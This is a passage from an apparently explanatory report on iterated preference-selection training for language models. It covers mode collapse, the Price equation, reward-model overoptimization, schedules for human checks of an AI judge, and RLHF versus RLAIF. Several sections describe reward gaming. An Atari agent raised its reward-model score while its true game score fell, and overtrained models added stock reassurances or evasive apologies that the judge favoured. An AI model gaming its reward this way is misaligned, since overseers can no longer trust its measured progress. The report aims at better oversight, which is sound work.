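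The number of rounds therefore sets how far the model can move. Ten rounds correspond to a penalty weight of 0.1 and fifty rounds to 0.02, so a loop that seems constrained in each round can become almost unconstrained over many rounds. This correspondence is exact only if retraining reproduces the picks perfectly, people's preferences stay the same and the pools are very large.

### Gains shrink as answers become alike

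Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where Var is the variance across the model's answers and r* is the highest reward that the original model can reach. In the very-large-pool limit, the exact gain is the variance divided by the current average. At the start of the example, evasive notes have e^r = 1 and frank ones have e^r = 2.72, so the average is 1.34 and the variance 0.47. The guaranteed gain is 0.17 and the actual gain 0.35.

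A model whose answers all have the same reward gains nothing, because no answer is more likely to be picked than another. In the example, the model changes fastest when frank and evasive notes are about equally common. Its share of admissions rises by 24 percentage points in the second round but only 10 in the fourth. In the long run, the variance in reward falls to zero, and the model gives only answers with the highest reward available at the start.

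If the original model's best notes admit one flaw each, the loop makes every note like those but never produces one that lists every flaw. A model that lists every flaw in 0% of its notes at the start stays at 0%, because the loop only multiplies the existing rate. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found the same result in a small simulation with 16 possible actions for each of 512 prompts, where a trait that no action displayed could not spread.

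The formula treats every answer as a separate item, but in a real network, training on one answer can change others. Training on notes that admit one flaw might teach the model to admit two. Developers can't count on this, so it is safer to introduce the missing behaviour with an instruction or a few human-written notes.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and an automatic selector kept 2,500 of them. When the selector favoured images that a classifier recognized as planes, the generator collapsed to planes over ten rounds. When it favoured images of any class that the classifier was confident about, the generator's output still became increasingly uneven across the ten classes. Because no person chose the images, the experiment illustrates the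 mathematics rather than how people choose.

### Losing variety, and ways to keep it

In the example, the aim is to end up with only frank notes. But the same process also removes everything else the selector ranks lower, including behaviour people may want back. If a faulty judge gave evasive notes a reward advantage of 1, ten rounds with very large pools would cut admissions from 20% of notes to about one in 90,000. A later pool of eight notes would then almost never contain an admission for a person to pick.

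In theory, answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so the coding model would still admit flaws in many ways. Real training may not preserve this variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a small KL penalty can cause collapse when a network can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. Once the penalty is small enough, even a slight increase in the share of acceptable answers outweighs any loss of variety, so training tends towards a model that repeats a few reliable answers. The coding model might learn one stock admission and attach it to every program. A loop with many rounds runs this risk because it acts like RLHF with a small penalty.

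A stronger KL penalty helps but can reduce accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the variety of a model's outputs keeps falling without the penalty, which preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy. The trade-off is better when the original model is already capable. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that, in experiments on mathematics, a stronger penalty delayed collapse but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompt templates instead.

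*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a penalty can counteract this pressure but not remove it. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that rare good outcomes count for more and the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This is useful when several answers are good, but less useful for training candour. If frank notes earned a reward of 4 and evasive ones a reward of 1, a fifth of the notes would still be evasive.

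Developers can also mix reference data into each round's training set. Suppose half of the training notes are winners and half come from the original model, which admits flaws 20% of the time. With very large pools, the share of admissions rises to 30%, 37%, 41% and 43% over four rounds and settles at 44%. If only a tenth of the notes come from the original model, the share settles at 88%. The reference notes keep variety in the model by reintroducing everything the original model writes, including evasive notes.

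Ferbach and colleagues prove that such a mixture still raises the average of e^r above its starting level. They also prove a limit on how far the model can drift, but only if winners make up less than 1/K of the training data, or less than an eighth with eight notes per pick. In their image experiment, where two-thirds of the training data were real pictures, the ten classes stayed roughly equal while the reward rose and then levelled off.

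Storing older variants, as EvoPref's archive does, avoids this compromise because the current model doesn't have to train on them. Developers can return an old variant to the pool when the current ones become too similar.

### Selecting by more than one preference

A model can sometimes keep producing different kinds of answers without reference data. Falahati and colleagues studied a loop that selects answers using the rewards of two groups with different tastes. Each pick uses the first group's reward with probability q and the second group's otherwise. The model keeps producing both groups' favourite kinds of answers if the two sets of favourites are sufficiently distinct and the selection doesn't favour answers outside them.

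Suppose 60% of the picks come from programmers who want every flaw listed and 40% from managers who want a one-line warning. Each group gives its favourite kind of note a reward advantage of Δ. When Δ is large, the model ends up writing the two kinds about 60% and 40% of the time. When it is small, each group often picks the other's favourite, which Falahati and colleagues call *leakage*. If these are the only two kinds of note and the pools are very large, their update rule implies that the programmers' favourite settles at a share of

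(q(1 + κ) − κ) / (1 − κ), with κ = e^(−Δ)

At Δ = 3 this gives 61%, close to the programmers' share of the picks, and at Δ = 1 it gives 72%. If programmers made more than 73% of the picks at Δ = 1, the managers' favourite would disappear.

The image experiments also show that a minority preference needs a substantial share of the picks to survive. Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with preferences for different classes and measured variety by the entropy of the classes, which is 2.30 when all ten are equally common. A single preference left an entropy of 0.03. Two preferences with equal influence left 1.10, a 60–40 split left 0.79, and a 70–30 split left 0.04. With five equal preferences, entropy was 1.69 and the images were much better by a standard measure of quality.

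Their experiment closest to training values used the language model Qwen-2.5-1.5B. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 continuations, automatic scorers rated them, and the model trained on the selected ones. Selecting only for helpfulness or only for safety made the model worse at the other. Using each scorer for half of the picks kept both qualities at competitive levels. With both scorers, about 60% of the word pairs in the outputs were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% with a single scorer.

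When leakage is negligible, the final mixture is also a weighted *Nash bargaining solution*. Among all mixtures of the two kinds of note, it maximizes the product of the groups' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that group's share of the picks. This protects minorities better than the preference game in which a 51% majority gets everything. But it works only if developers keep the groups' choices separate, because training one reward model on everyone's labels gives the loop a single reward again. The method also preserves notes that hide flaws if one group prefers them.

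### The Price equation

To follow one value through these changes, researchers can use the *Price equation*, a formula from evolutionary biology for how the average of a trait changes between generations. Soubki and colleagues derive it for model training. Give each answer a value score s, here 1 if it admits the flaw and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The new average of s is then the old average of ω × s, and the old average of ω is 1. Subtracting the old average of s gives

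change in average value = average(ω × s) − average(ω) × average(s) = Cov(ω, s)

This covariance is the *selection term*. In the first round of the example with very large pools, admissions rise from 20% to 40.5%, so ω is 2.02 for frank notes. The average of ω × s is 0.2 × 2.02, or 0.405, and subtracting 0.2 leaves a gain of 20.5 percentage points.

The full equation adds a *transmission term*, average(ω × Δs), for cases where the score of the same answer changes between rounds. This can happen if researchers measure a value from the model's internal state. The term is zero if the score depends only on the text, because the same note contains the same admission of a flaw whichever model wrote it.

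Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the same equation to describe both natural selection and gradient descent. But according to *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), the equation is a form of accounting and doesn't predict which answers will become more likely. It becomes useful for forecasting when developers can estimate ω in advance. Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters, calculating ω from successive checkpoints. The resulting estimates closely matched changes in how often the model followed a user's wrong hints, a habit that the reward did not target.

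### Spread times agreement

A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. For a judge that scores a pool and keeps the best answers, this leads to an approximate rule:

kept average − pool average ≈ i × agreement × spread

Here spread is a standard deviation, and i measures how strict the selection is. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, i is 0.56 for keeping one of two, 0.95 for keeping two of six and 1.42 for keeping one of eight. With two of six, i is close enough to 1 to leave out.

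Suppose the eight coding variants admit 50% of their flaws on average, with a spread of 15 points, and the judge's agreement is 0.4. The winner should be about 1.42 × 0.4 × 15, or 8.5 points, above average. If the spread is only 2 points, the winner should be about 1 point above average with the same judge. If the spread is 15 points but the agreement is −0.2, the winner should be about 4 points less candid than the average variant.

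Animal and plant breeders add one more factor. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* states their rule, the *breeder's equation*:

R = h² × S

S is the difference between the selected parents and the whole population, R is the resulting change in the next generation, and h², the *heritability*, is the fraction of the difference that the parents pass on. Copying a variant's weights passes on its full real advantage, but not the luck that raised its measured rating. In the earlier example of 27 variants whose true ratings varied as much as the measurement error, half of the winner's lead disappeared in a second test, which corresponds to a heritability of 0.5.

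### Testing the rule on language models

A July 2026 experiment on *value dynamics*, or how values change in such loops, tested these ideas on two language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. The researcher first fine-tuned them to have an unusual value, either a taste for risk or a tendency to write insecure code, and then ran them through rounds of selection. The researcher varied the judge between runs, as well as the sources of the candidate answers and of the answers they competed against.

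In each round, the model wrote six candidate answers to every prompt. The judge compared each one with an alternative answer and kept the two it most preferred. The model then trained on the kept answers, and its value was measured again on separate prompts. For risk, the measure was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky gamble. For insecure code, the trained model answered three questions about its coding habits, and the original model rated the answers from 0 to 1. This second measure covers the model's descriptions of its code rather than the code itself.

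The simplest forecast was that the model's next value would equal the average value of the kept answers, which amounts to a heritability of 1. Over 340 rounds, this forecast was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Some error is unavoidable because each measurement uses a limited number of answers.

Across 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the gap between the kept answers and the pool. This close fit is unsurprising, because the calculation used the judge's actual scores from the same round, and the Price equation implies that these quantities are closely related.

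Forecasting whole runs was a harder test. Using only the spread, agreement and pool composition from the first round, the rule predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. The rule's error grew only from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. The values moved most in the first few rounds and then levelled off, as in the theory of Ferbach and colleagues.

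The researcher also added random errors to the forecasts, matching the size of the errors seen in the measurements, the judge's picks and the training. Simulated runs then behaved much like real ones. They changed direction 1.22 times on average, compared with 1.20 for real runs, and their final values had a standard deviation of 0.387, against 0.370. The bands meant to contain 80% of final values contained 89%, so they were slightly too wide.

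Two interventions changed the spread and the agreement directly. In one run, the candidates had become so similar that the value had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the judge's choices could change the value again. In another run, the model's preference for risk had risen near the top of the scale. The researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer, which set agreement to −1, and the value fell. Each intervention was tried only once, so the results are encouraging but don't give a reliable estimate of the effect. In the coding example, the equivalent steps would be adding notes from an older model when the pool has become uniform and replacing a judge that favours evasive notes.

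The experiment was also limited to two small models and short loops. It trained the models only on kept answers, so the rule may work differently with DPO or reinforcement learning. Automatic judges made the choices, so the results don't show how occasional human labels would affect a run. Risk-taking and self-described coding habits may also be easier to shift than honesty.

Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement during a run. A judge that distinguishes well among the first candidates may do worse, or even favour the opposite value, once training has changed the candidates. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, these changes raised the value in some runs and lowered it in others. A measurement from the first round couldn't have predicted the direction of each run.

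## How often people must be asked

Because a judge's agreement with human choices can change during a run, developers have to keep measuring it, which requires new human labels each time. If they check too rarely, the loop can spend many rounds selecting for the judge's mistakes. If they collect a large batch of labels after every round, they use up much of the human time that the judge saves.

### Why a judge becomes outdated

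Suppose developers train a judge on pairs of notes from the original coding model. In those notes, frankness and an apologetic tone usually go together, so the judge learns to favour both. Selection then makes apologetic notes common, including some that apologize at length without naming a flaw. The original model hardly ever wrote such notes, so the judge had no labels from which to learn to mark them down. The judge picks them, and the next model writes more of them. This happens because selection favours the outputs with the highest scores, which include those the judge overrates most.

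Labelling more of the original notes doesn't solve this. A reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, so training fits it as well as possible to the labelled outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this fit is generally not the best one for a later model's outputs, even with unlimited labels.

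Their remedy is to train the reward model again on the old labels, giving each labelled pair of outputs A and B the weight

w = (π_new(A) / π_old(A)) × (π_new(B) / π_old(B))

where π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the current and original models give an output. Pairs that the current model is more likely to write therefore count for more. On summaries and chatbot answers, this produced better models than standard RLHF or DPO, without any new labels.

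But the weights become very uneven as the model changes. If the coding model goes from admitting flaws in 20% of its notes to 80%, and nothing else changes, a pair of frank notes gets a weight of 16, a mixed pair 1 and a pair of evasive notes 1/16. Only 4% of the old pairs contain two frank notes, but they make up 64% of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 old labels then carry about as much information as 95 fresh ones. Reweighting can lengthen the check interval somewhat, but it can't teach the judge about a kind of note that doesn't appear in the old pairs.

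### The overoptimization curve

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its true game score fell sharply.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the whole curve for language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers optimized answers against the smaller models. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

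choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises and β how strongly the judge's errors reduce it. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, it peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20, then falls to 1.3 at a divergence of 64 and to zero at about 148.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more labels raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, though a judge built on a stronger language model may need fewer. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Training directly on pairs, as DPO does, doesn't avoid overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning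 formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's choices replace the gold score.

A very large first batch of labels might seem to make later checks unnecessary. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that it has a limited effect in a simplified model of the problem. The gain in true reward can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of labels, σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true rewards, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the model further can't raise this limit and risks overoptimization. If p is 10%, that happens at about 5.3 with 1,000 labels, 7.6 with 10,000 and 9.9 with 100,000.

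Aouad and colleagues then tested how the best achievable gain varies with M, using 600 to 300,000 labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The square root of ln M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Both fitted far better than a straight line, so ten times as many labels allow only a little more safe movement. The result covers labels gathered once, and the researchers leave collecting labels during training to future work.

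### Refreshing the judge

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of new labels. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stretches and train a new judge before each, the predicted gain becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

In the example, at a KL divergence of 64, one judge gives a gain of 1.3, two give 3.6, four give 5.8 and eight give 8.0. Each doubling in the number of judges adds about 2.2 to the gain but requires twice as many batches of labels. The calculation assumes that every new judge is as good on its own model's outputs as the first judge was. The gains must eventually stop as more judges are added.

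Switching to a new judge of the same quality also does not reduce random errors, so the new judge still picks some answers that it overrates by chance. Reducing these errors requires a better judge or more labels per batch.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the reward model on new choices over four passes. In each pass, a small language model answered 1,000 instructions, and a larger reward model chose between its answers in place of people. A new reward model learned from these choices and was used to train the language model. In the first pass, the larger reward model's score for the answers, called the gold score, turned negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive beyond that point. Most methods gained little after the third pass, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.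 Training each reward model on all the choices so far worked better than using only the newest ones.

Restarting each pass from the original language model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest model instead, it overoptimized again in the second pass and never recovered, although the same way of combining labels worked with restarts. Averaging the latest weights with earlier ones helped but did not fix the worst runs. Copying a winning variant's weights into the next round carries the same risk, because a late check may improve the judge without repairing the model. Developers should therefore save the model at every successful check so they can return to it.

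Wolf and colleagues credit Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant with introducing this iterated approach. Anthropic reported updating its models with fresh labels about once a week, and Meta collected labels for Llama 2 in weekly batches in 2023. A weekly schedule is convenient for raters, but it is little guide to how often a judge needs checking, because a model can go through one round or fifty in a week.

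### Labels in one batch, several batches or a steady stream

Asghari and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of labelling schedules. They trained the same model in four ways, with up to 200,000 labels:

| Schedule | When labels arrive | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Once | All before training | One reward model guides the whole run |
| Periodic | 25,600 at a time (400 batches of 64) | Both models train again from their starting points, using all labels so far |
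| Continuous | 64 at a time | Both models change slightly after each batch |
| Continuous, guided by uncertainty | 64 at a time | The same, but raters see the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain |

All three alternatives did much better than gathering the labels once. Shorter periods help more, according to Asghari and colleagues, but retraining both models each time soon takes too much compute, a problem that small continuous updates avoid.

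Fresh labels did not make continuous training stable by themselves. Earlier versions improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number, ε, to the training signal for each answer:

signal = predicted probability of winning − 1/2 + ε

This pushes winning answers up slightly more than it pushes losing ones down. Lowering the learning rate or going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse also helped, but less. A sudden fall in quality can therefore come from the training method as well as from an outdated judge.

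For the fourth schedule, the researchers added an ensemble of 100 small predictors to the reward model and chose the pair of responses on which their predictions varied most. When asked for the sentiment of a remark about drinking water, the model produced "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a pair that would have given the reward model almost no new information. The method chose "positive" and "Neutral" instead. This schedule needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match 200,000 gathered once, so the tenfold reduction comes from the choice of pairs as well as the timing.

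Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels collected this way would match a billion gathered once, a thousandfold saving. They obtained this figure by fitting the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants, and then extending the curves. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as any run used, so the prediction depends heavily on the curves keeping their shape.

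The simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also used to calculate the final win rates, so learning to exploit a quirk of the rater would have raised the trained model's measured win rate. The comparison between the four schedules is still informative because they all used the same rater, but real people might prefer different answers.

The experiment used few labels but needed them often. Collecting 20,000 labels takes about 310 batches. If 64 people worked at once and took two minutes per comparison, training would wait about ten hours for them. A large developer could manage that delay, but people would have to be available throughout the run. It is unknown how much of the saving would remain if the same labels were collected in ten batches of 2,000.

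### ALMA's ten rounds without new labels

In *ALMA*, Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) went to the other extreme and gathered every label before selection began. They started with Llama 3 8B, a model without instruction training, and 5,000 example answers from a public dataset. Human annotators also scored two answers to each of 2,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers used these 4,000 scores to train the model as a judge. Averaging the eleven possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 67% to 85%. Training it on 20,000 of its own judgments raised that to 86%.

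In each of the ten rounds that followed, the judge picked the best of 200 answers to each of 50,000 new prompts, and the researchers retrained the original model on all the picks so far. The final model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 22.8%, compared with 22.9% for Meta's own instruction-trained version, which learned from millions of human annotations. Earlier methods had typically stopped improving after about three rounds.

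ALMA's design may have kept the judge from having to score unfamiliar kinds of answers. From the second round of selection onwards, two-thirds of the answers came from two checkpoints saved before the judge had selected anything, and every round restarted training from the original weights. When Yasunaga and colleagues used only the latest checkpoint, the model invented facts more often and did worse on science questions. This suggests that developers can ask people less often if they limit how much the outputs change. But ALMA's approach also keeps bringing back the original model's behaviour, which is a disadvantage if that model is rarely candid.

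The result is also weaker evidence for values than for general helpfulness. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and a reward model graded the answers, so nobody measured whether the judge's choices still matched people's after ten rounds. The judge was right on only 54% of RewardBench's hard chat comparisons, close to guessing. Yasunaga and colleagues leave a fuller study of safety to future work.

### When a new batch is worth collecting

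*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) analyses a rule for asking people only when there is enough to learn. The program collects unlabelled pairs and tracks how much information they would provide about the reward. It requests a batch of labels when this total has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last batch. In the simplest case, with one unknown quantity and C = 1, it requests batches after roughly 1, 2, 4 and 8 pairs, and so on, so a thousand pairs need about ten batches and a million need about twenty.

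Waiting in this way provably increases the bound on the total loss from poor choices by a factor of only √(1 + C), or 1.41 when C = 1. In the worst case, people still give as many labels, but on far fewer occasions. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the method did about as well as training on the true reward.

This supports asking often at first and less often later, as Christiano and colleagues did when they reduced their labelling rate during training. But the theory assumes that preferences follow a fixed formula with known inputs, so old labels always remain valid. A language model can start writing kinds of notes that its judge has never seen, so the time between human checks needs an upper limit.

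Frequent labels can also be wasted on the wrong comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with one good option and two equally poor ones. An existing method can keep comparing the poor options with each other and almost never try the good one. There is at least a 16% chance that this lasts for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the maximum reward to the KL penalty's weight, reaching about 240 million at a ratio of 20. Comparing every answer with one from a fixed reference model can also fail, because a weak reference loses almost every time.

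Li and Yan's method compares the latest model's answers with the previous model's. In a loop with rare checks, developers could show people current notes beside notes saved at the last check. If people prefer the older notes, the loop has made the model worse since then, regardless of the judge's scores.

### Setting the check interval

No single frequency suits every training loop, because how long a judge stays reliable depends on its quality, the number of labels it was trained on and how much each round changes the model. The available evidence supports setting a maximum interval between human checks, and checking sooner when certain measurements change.

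The maximum number of rounds between human checks can be calculated from the rule that each round changes a value by about i × agreement × spread. Suppose a judge's agreement could fall to −0.2 without anyone noticing. With the earlier example's spread of 15 percentage points, candour then falls by about 4.3 points per round, so developers who can tolerate a loss of 10 points can run at most two rounds between checks. With a spread of 8 points, the loss is about 2.3 points per round and they can run four. These figures assume that developers copy the winner's weights.

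Developers can measure KL divergence without human judgments and use it to trigger an earlier check. They can label heavily in a pilot run, note the divergence at which the judge starts to fail, and ask people again at half that divergence in later runs. The threshold applies only to the training method used in the pilot. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than picking the best of n answers to achieve the same improvement. They also warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while KL divergence stays low.

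A shrinking spread among the variants is another reason to ask people early. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a reward model's errors become hard to correct once the model stops producing varied answers. The spread is small whether every variant admits 90% of its flaws or every variant admits 10%, so a small spread doesn't show that the variants are good. Developers could ask people to choose when the spread has halved, while the variants still differ.

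The most direct sign is a fall in the *match rate*, the share of new pairs of outputs on which the judge and a person make the same choice. If the judge and the person each choose the first output half the time, the correlation between their choices is twice the match rate minus 1. A fall in the match rate from 75% to 65% cuts the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3. If people's choices track candour well, progress per round also falls by about 40%.

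### A check with 125 labels

To test for that fall, developers draw random pairs from the current pool and have people label them without seeing the judge's choices. A one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs

n = [(1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.75 − 0.65)]²

which is about 125 labels. The judge fails if it matches people on 85 pairs or fewer. At two minutes per pair, the check takes a little over four hours of work. Detecting a fall to 70% would take about 480 labels, while a fall to 60% would take only 56. A judge whose choices had a correlation of −0.2 with people's would match them on about 40% of pairs, and even 25 labels would usually reveal that.

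The match rate can fall because the judge has become outdated or because the pairs have become harder to judge. As the variants become more alike, people find the pairs harder too and disagree more with one another. Developers can tell the two causes apart by having a second person label some of the pairs. If people still agree with one another as often as before, the judge is outdated. If they agree less often, the developers may need more varied variants or clearer instructions for raters.

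When the judge passes, the developers save the model and continue. When it fails, they collect a larger batch from the current pool, retrain the judge on all labels so far and test it on pairs it has not trained on. They then return to the last saved model and rerun the rounds that followed it. They can add the 125 labels from the check to the training set.

The first check could come after one round. The interval would then double after each pass, up to the maximum, and return to one round after a failure. With a maximum of four rounds, a judge that never fails is checked after rounds 1, 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. That takes 750 labels over 20 rounds, or about 1.3% of the 56,000 comparisons possible with eight variants and a hundred programs. A sound judge has about a 26% chance of failing at least one of the six checks by chance, which means some extra labels and repeated rounds but doesn't harm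 the model.

### Why values may need more frequent checks than style

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly judges become outdated for values and for style in the same loop, but there are reasons to expect values to need more human labels. A change of style affects most of the words in a note, so if it adds 0.1 to the KL divergence per word, it adds 20 over a 200-word note. Going from admitting a flaw in 80% of notes to admitting it in 20% adds only about 0.83 if nothing else changes, which could easily fall below a KL threshold suited to style.

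There are also fewer chances to observe values than tone. Every note has a tone, but perhaps only one program in twenty has a serious flaw to disclose. About six of 125 random pairs would then test candour about serious flaws, so a full check would require about 2,500 pairs. Planting flaws in the test programs brings the number back to 125, though the judge may do better on planted flaws than on natural ones.

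Some features of style can also drift quickly, as when IPO's answers grew longer. A program can catch that by counting words after every round, but only a person, or a judge that people have recently checked, can tell whether a note plays down a serious flaw.

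## How the procedure compares with RLHF and RLAIF

The loop uses human choices, as RLHF does, but a model makes most of the choices, as in RLAIF. The table shows the usual form of each method, though real systems often mix them.

| | RLHF | RLAIF | The loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs compared | Usually two answers to one prompt | The same | Single answers, or whole variants over many tasks |
| Who judges | People, then a reward model that learned from them | A model, often following written principles | A judge in most rounds, people at checks |
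| Where human judgement enters | In each label | In the principles and examples | In occasional choices, which can also correct the judge |
| How credit reaches the weights | A score makes each answer more or less likely | The same | Training on winning answers, or copying the winner's weights |
| Human labels | Typically tens of thousands | None for values that the principles cover | Hundreds or thousands, spread over the run |
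| Computing | A reward model and one main model | The same, plus AI labelling | Every variant's work in every round, plus judging |
| What an outsider can inspect | The labels, if published | The principles and AI labels, if published | Old variants and the record of choices, if kept and published |

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the formal difference between RLHF and RLAIF is that RLAIF replaces the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model does. The rest of the training can stay the same. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human labels as noisy but not very biased, and of AI labels as biased but not very noisy.

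### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the best-known form of RLAIF. They wanted Anthropic's assistant to turn down harmful requests and explain why, and they used no human labels about harm. People wrote 16 short principles instead, along with some worked examples. Training then went as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that invites harm, such as a request to break into a neighbour's wifi. It often complies.
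2. The model criticizes its own answer according to a randomly drawn principle, then rewrites it. It does this four times.
3. A pretrained model learns from the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The resulting model writes two new answers to each harmful prompt.
5. A judge reads both answers with a randomly drawn principle and gives a probability that each is the better one.
6. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these AI labels about harmlessness and 135,296 human labels about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning follows, exactly as in RLHF.

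The judge's probabilities worked much better as labels than all-or-nothing choices. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were all close to 0% or 100%, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% improved the trained model's behaviour. Too much training still led to overoptimization, in which the model became harsh or added stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for.

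Human graders found the finished model more harmless than one trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the comparison was uneven, because Bai and colleagues told the graders to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. The two models had therefore learned different goals. This mismatch shows a practical advantage of principles, since developers can change the goal by rewriting a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new labels.

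Principles also make it easier for other people to take part. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a process for turning public input from an online discussion platform into training principles. By comparison, the principles behind RLHF labels are typically thin, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out, so labellers rely more on their own judgement.

### The first direct comparison

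Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, changed only the source of the labels. They took existing pairs of answers with human labels and had a large PaLM 2 model label the same pairs again. One reward model learned from each set of labels, and each then guided the training of the same small PaLM 2 model. People compared the results:

| Task | RLAIF beats starting model | RLHF beats starting model | RLAIF beats RLHF |
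|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 71% | 73% | 50% |
| Helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% | 52% |

No difference between the two methods in this table was statistically significant. For harmlessness, people rated each answer separately and judged 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model.

The judge's choices matched the human labels on only about 72% of the harmlessness pairs, yet training on those choices produced the more harmless model. The human labels may have contained more random errors, or the later raters may have applied a different standard. A loop that rejects its judge whenever the match rate is low could therefore reject a judge that is better than the labels. Labels from a second person would help here too.

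In another experiment, the judge was the same model that training started from. It scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, so there was no reward model to become outdated. People preferred the trained model's helpful dialogue to the original's 66% of the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining AI and human labels gave no improvement over human labels alone.

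### Equal budgets instead of equal numbers

Human labels cost more than synthetic ones, so comparing equal numbers of each hides part of the trade-off. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two on equal budgets. They estimated that a human label costs $1.30 and that a synthetic example, made up of a conversation, two answers and a judge's choice, costs one or two cents. For $1,000, developers could buy 769 human labels or about 98,000 synthetic examples of helpfulness.

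For three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, the first few hundred dollars spent on synthetic data produced most of its gain. Human labels for helpfulness became competitive only at $13,000, where they beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human labels never caught up with synthetic data. Training on a small human dataset could also make a model worse, as when one model's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human-labelled examples and recovered only after about 6,000.

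Some of the synthetic data's advantage may come from the answers rather than the labels. A model that already followed instructions wrote the synthetic answers, and training began by imitating the preferred ones. An AI judge also did the final scoring. However, on helpfulness it agreed with two human checkers 72% and 76% of the time, close to the 80% agreement between the checkers themselves.

The 750 labels in the earlier schedule of checks would cost $975 at $1.30 each. In these experiments, models trained on that many human labels for helpfulness changed little. A budget of this size may therefore be better spent on checking a judge than on training a model directly.

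Banerjee and colleagues found that splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data generally did worse than spending it all on the better source. They simply pooled the two kinds of data, so this is not strong evidence against the loop. Xu and colleagues had more success using human labels to correct the judge's likely mistakes. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) likewise treats the judge's preferences as a biased version of people's.

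### Comparisons on safety and values

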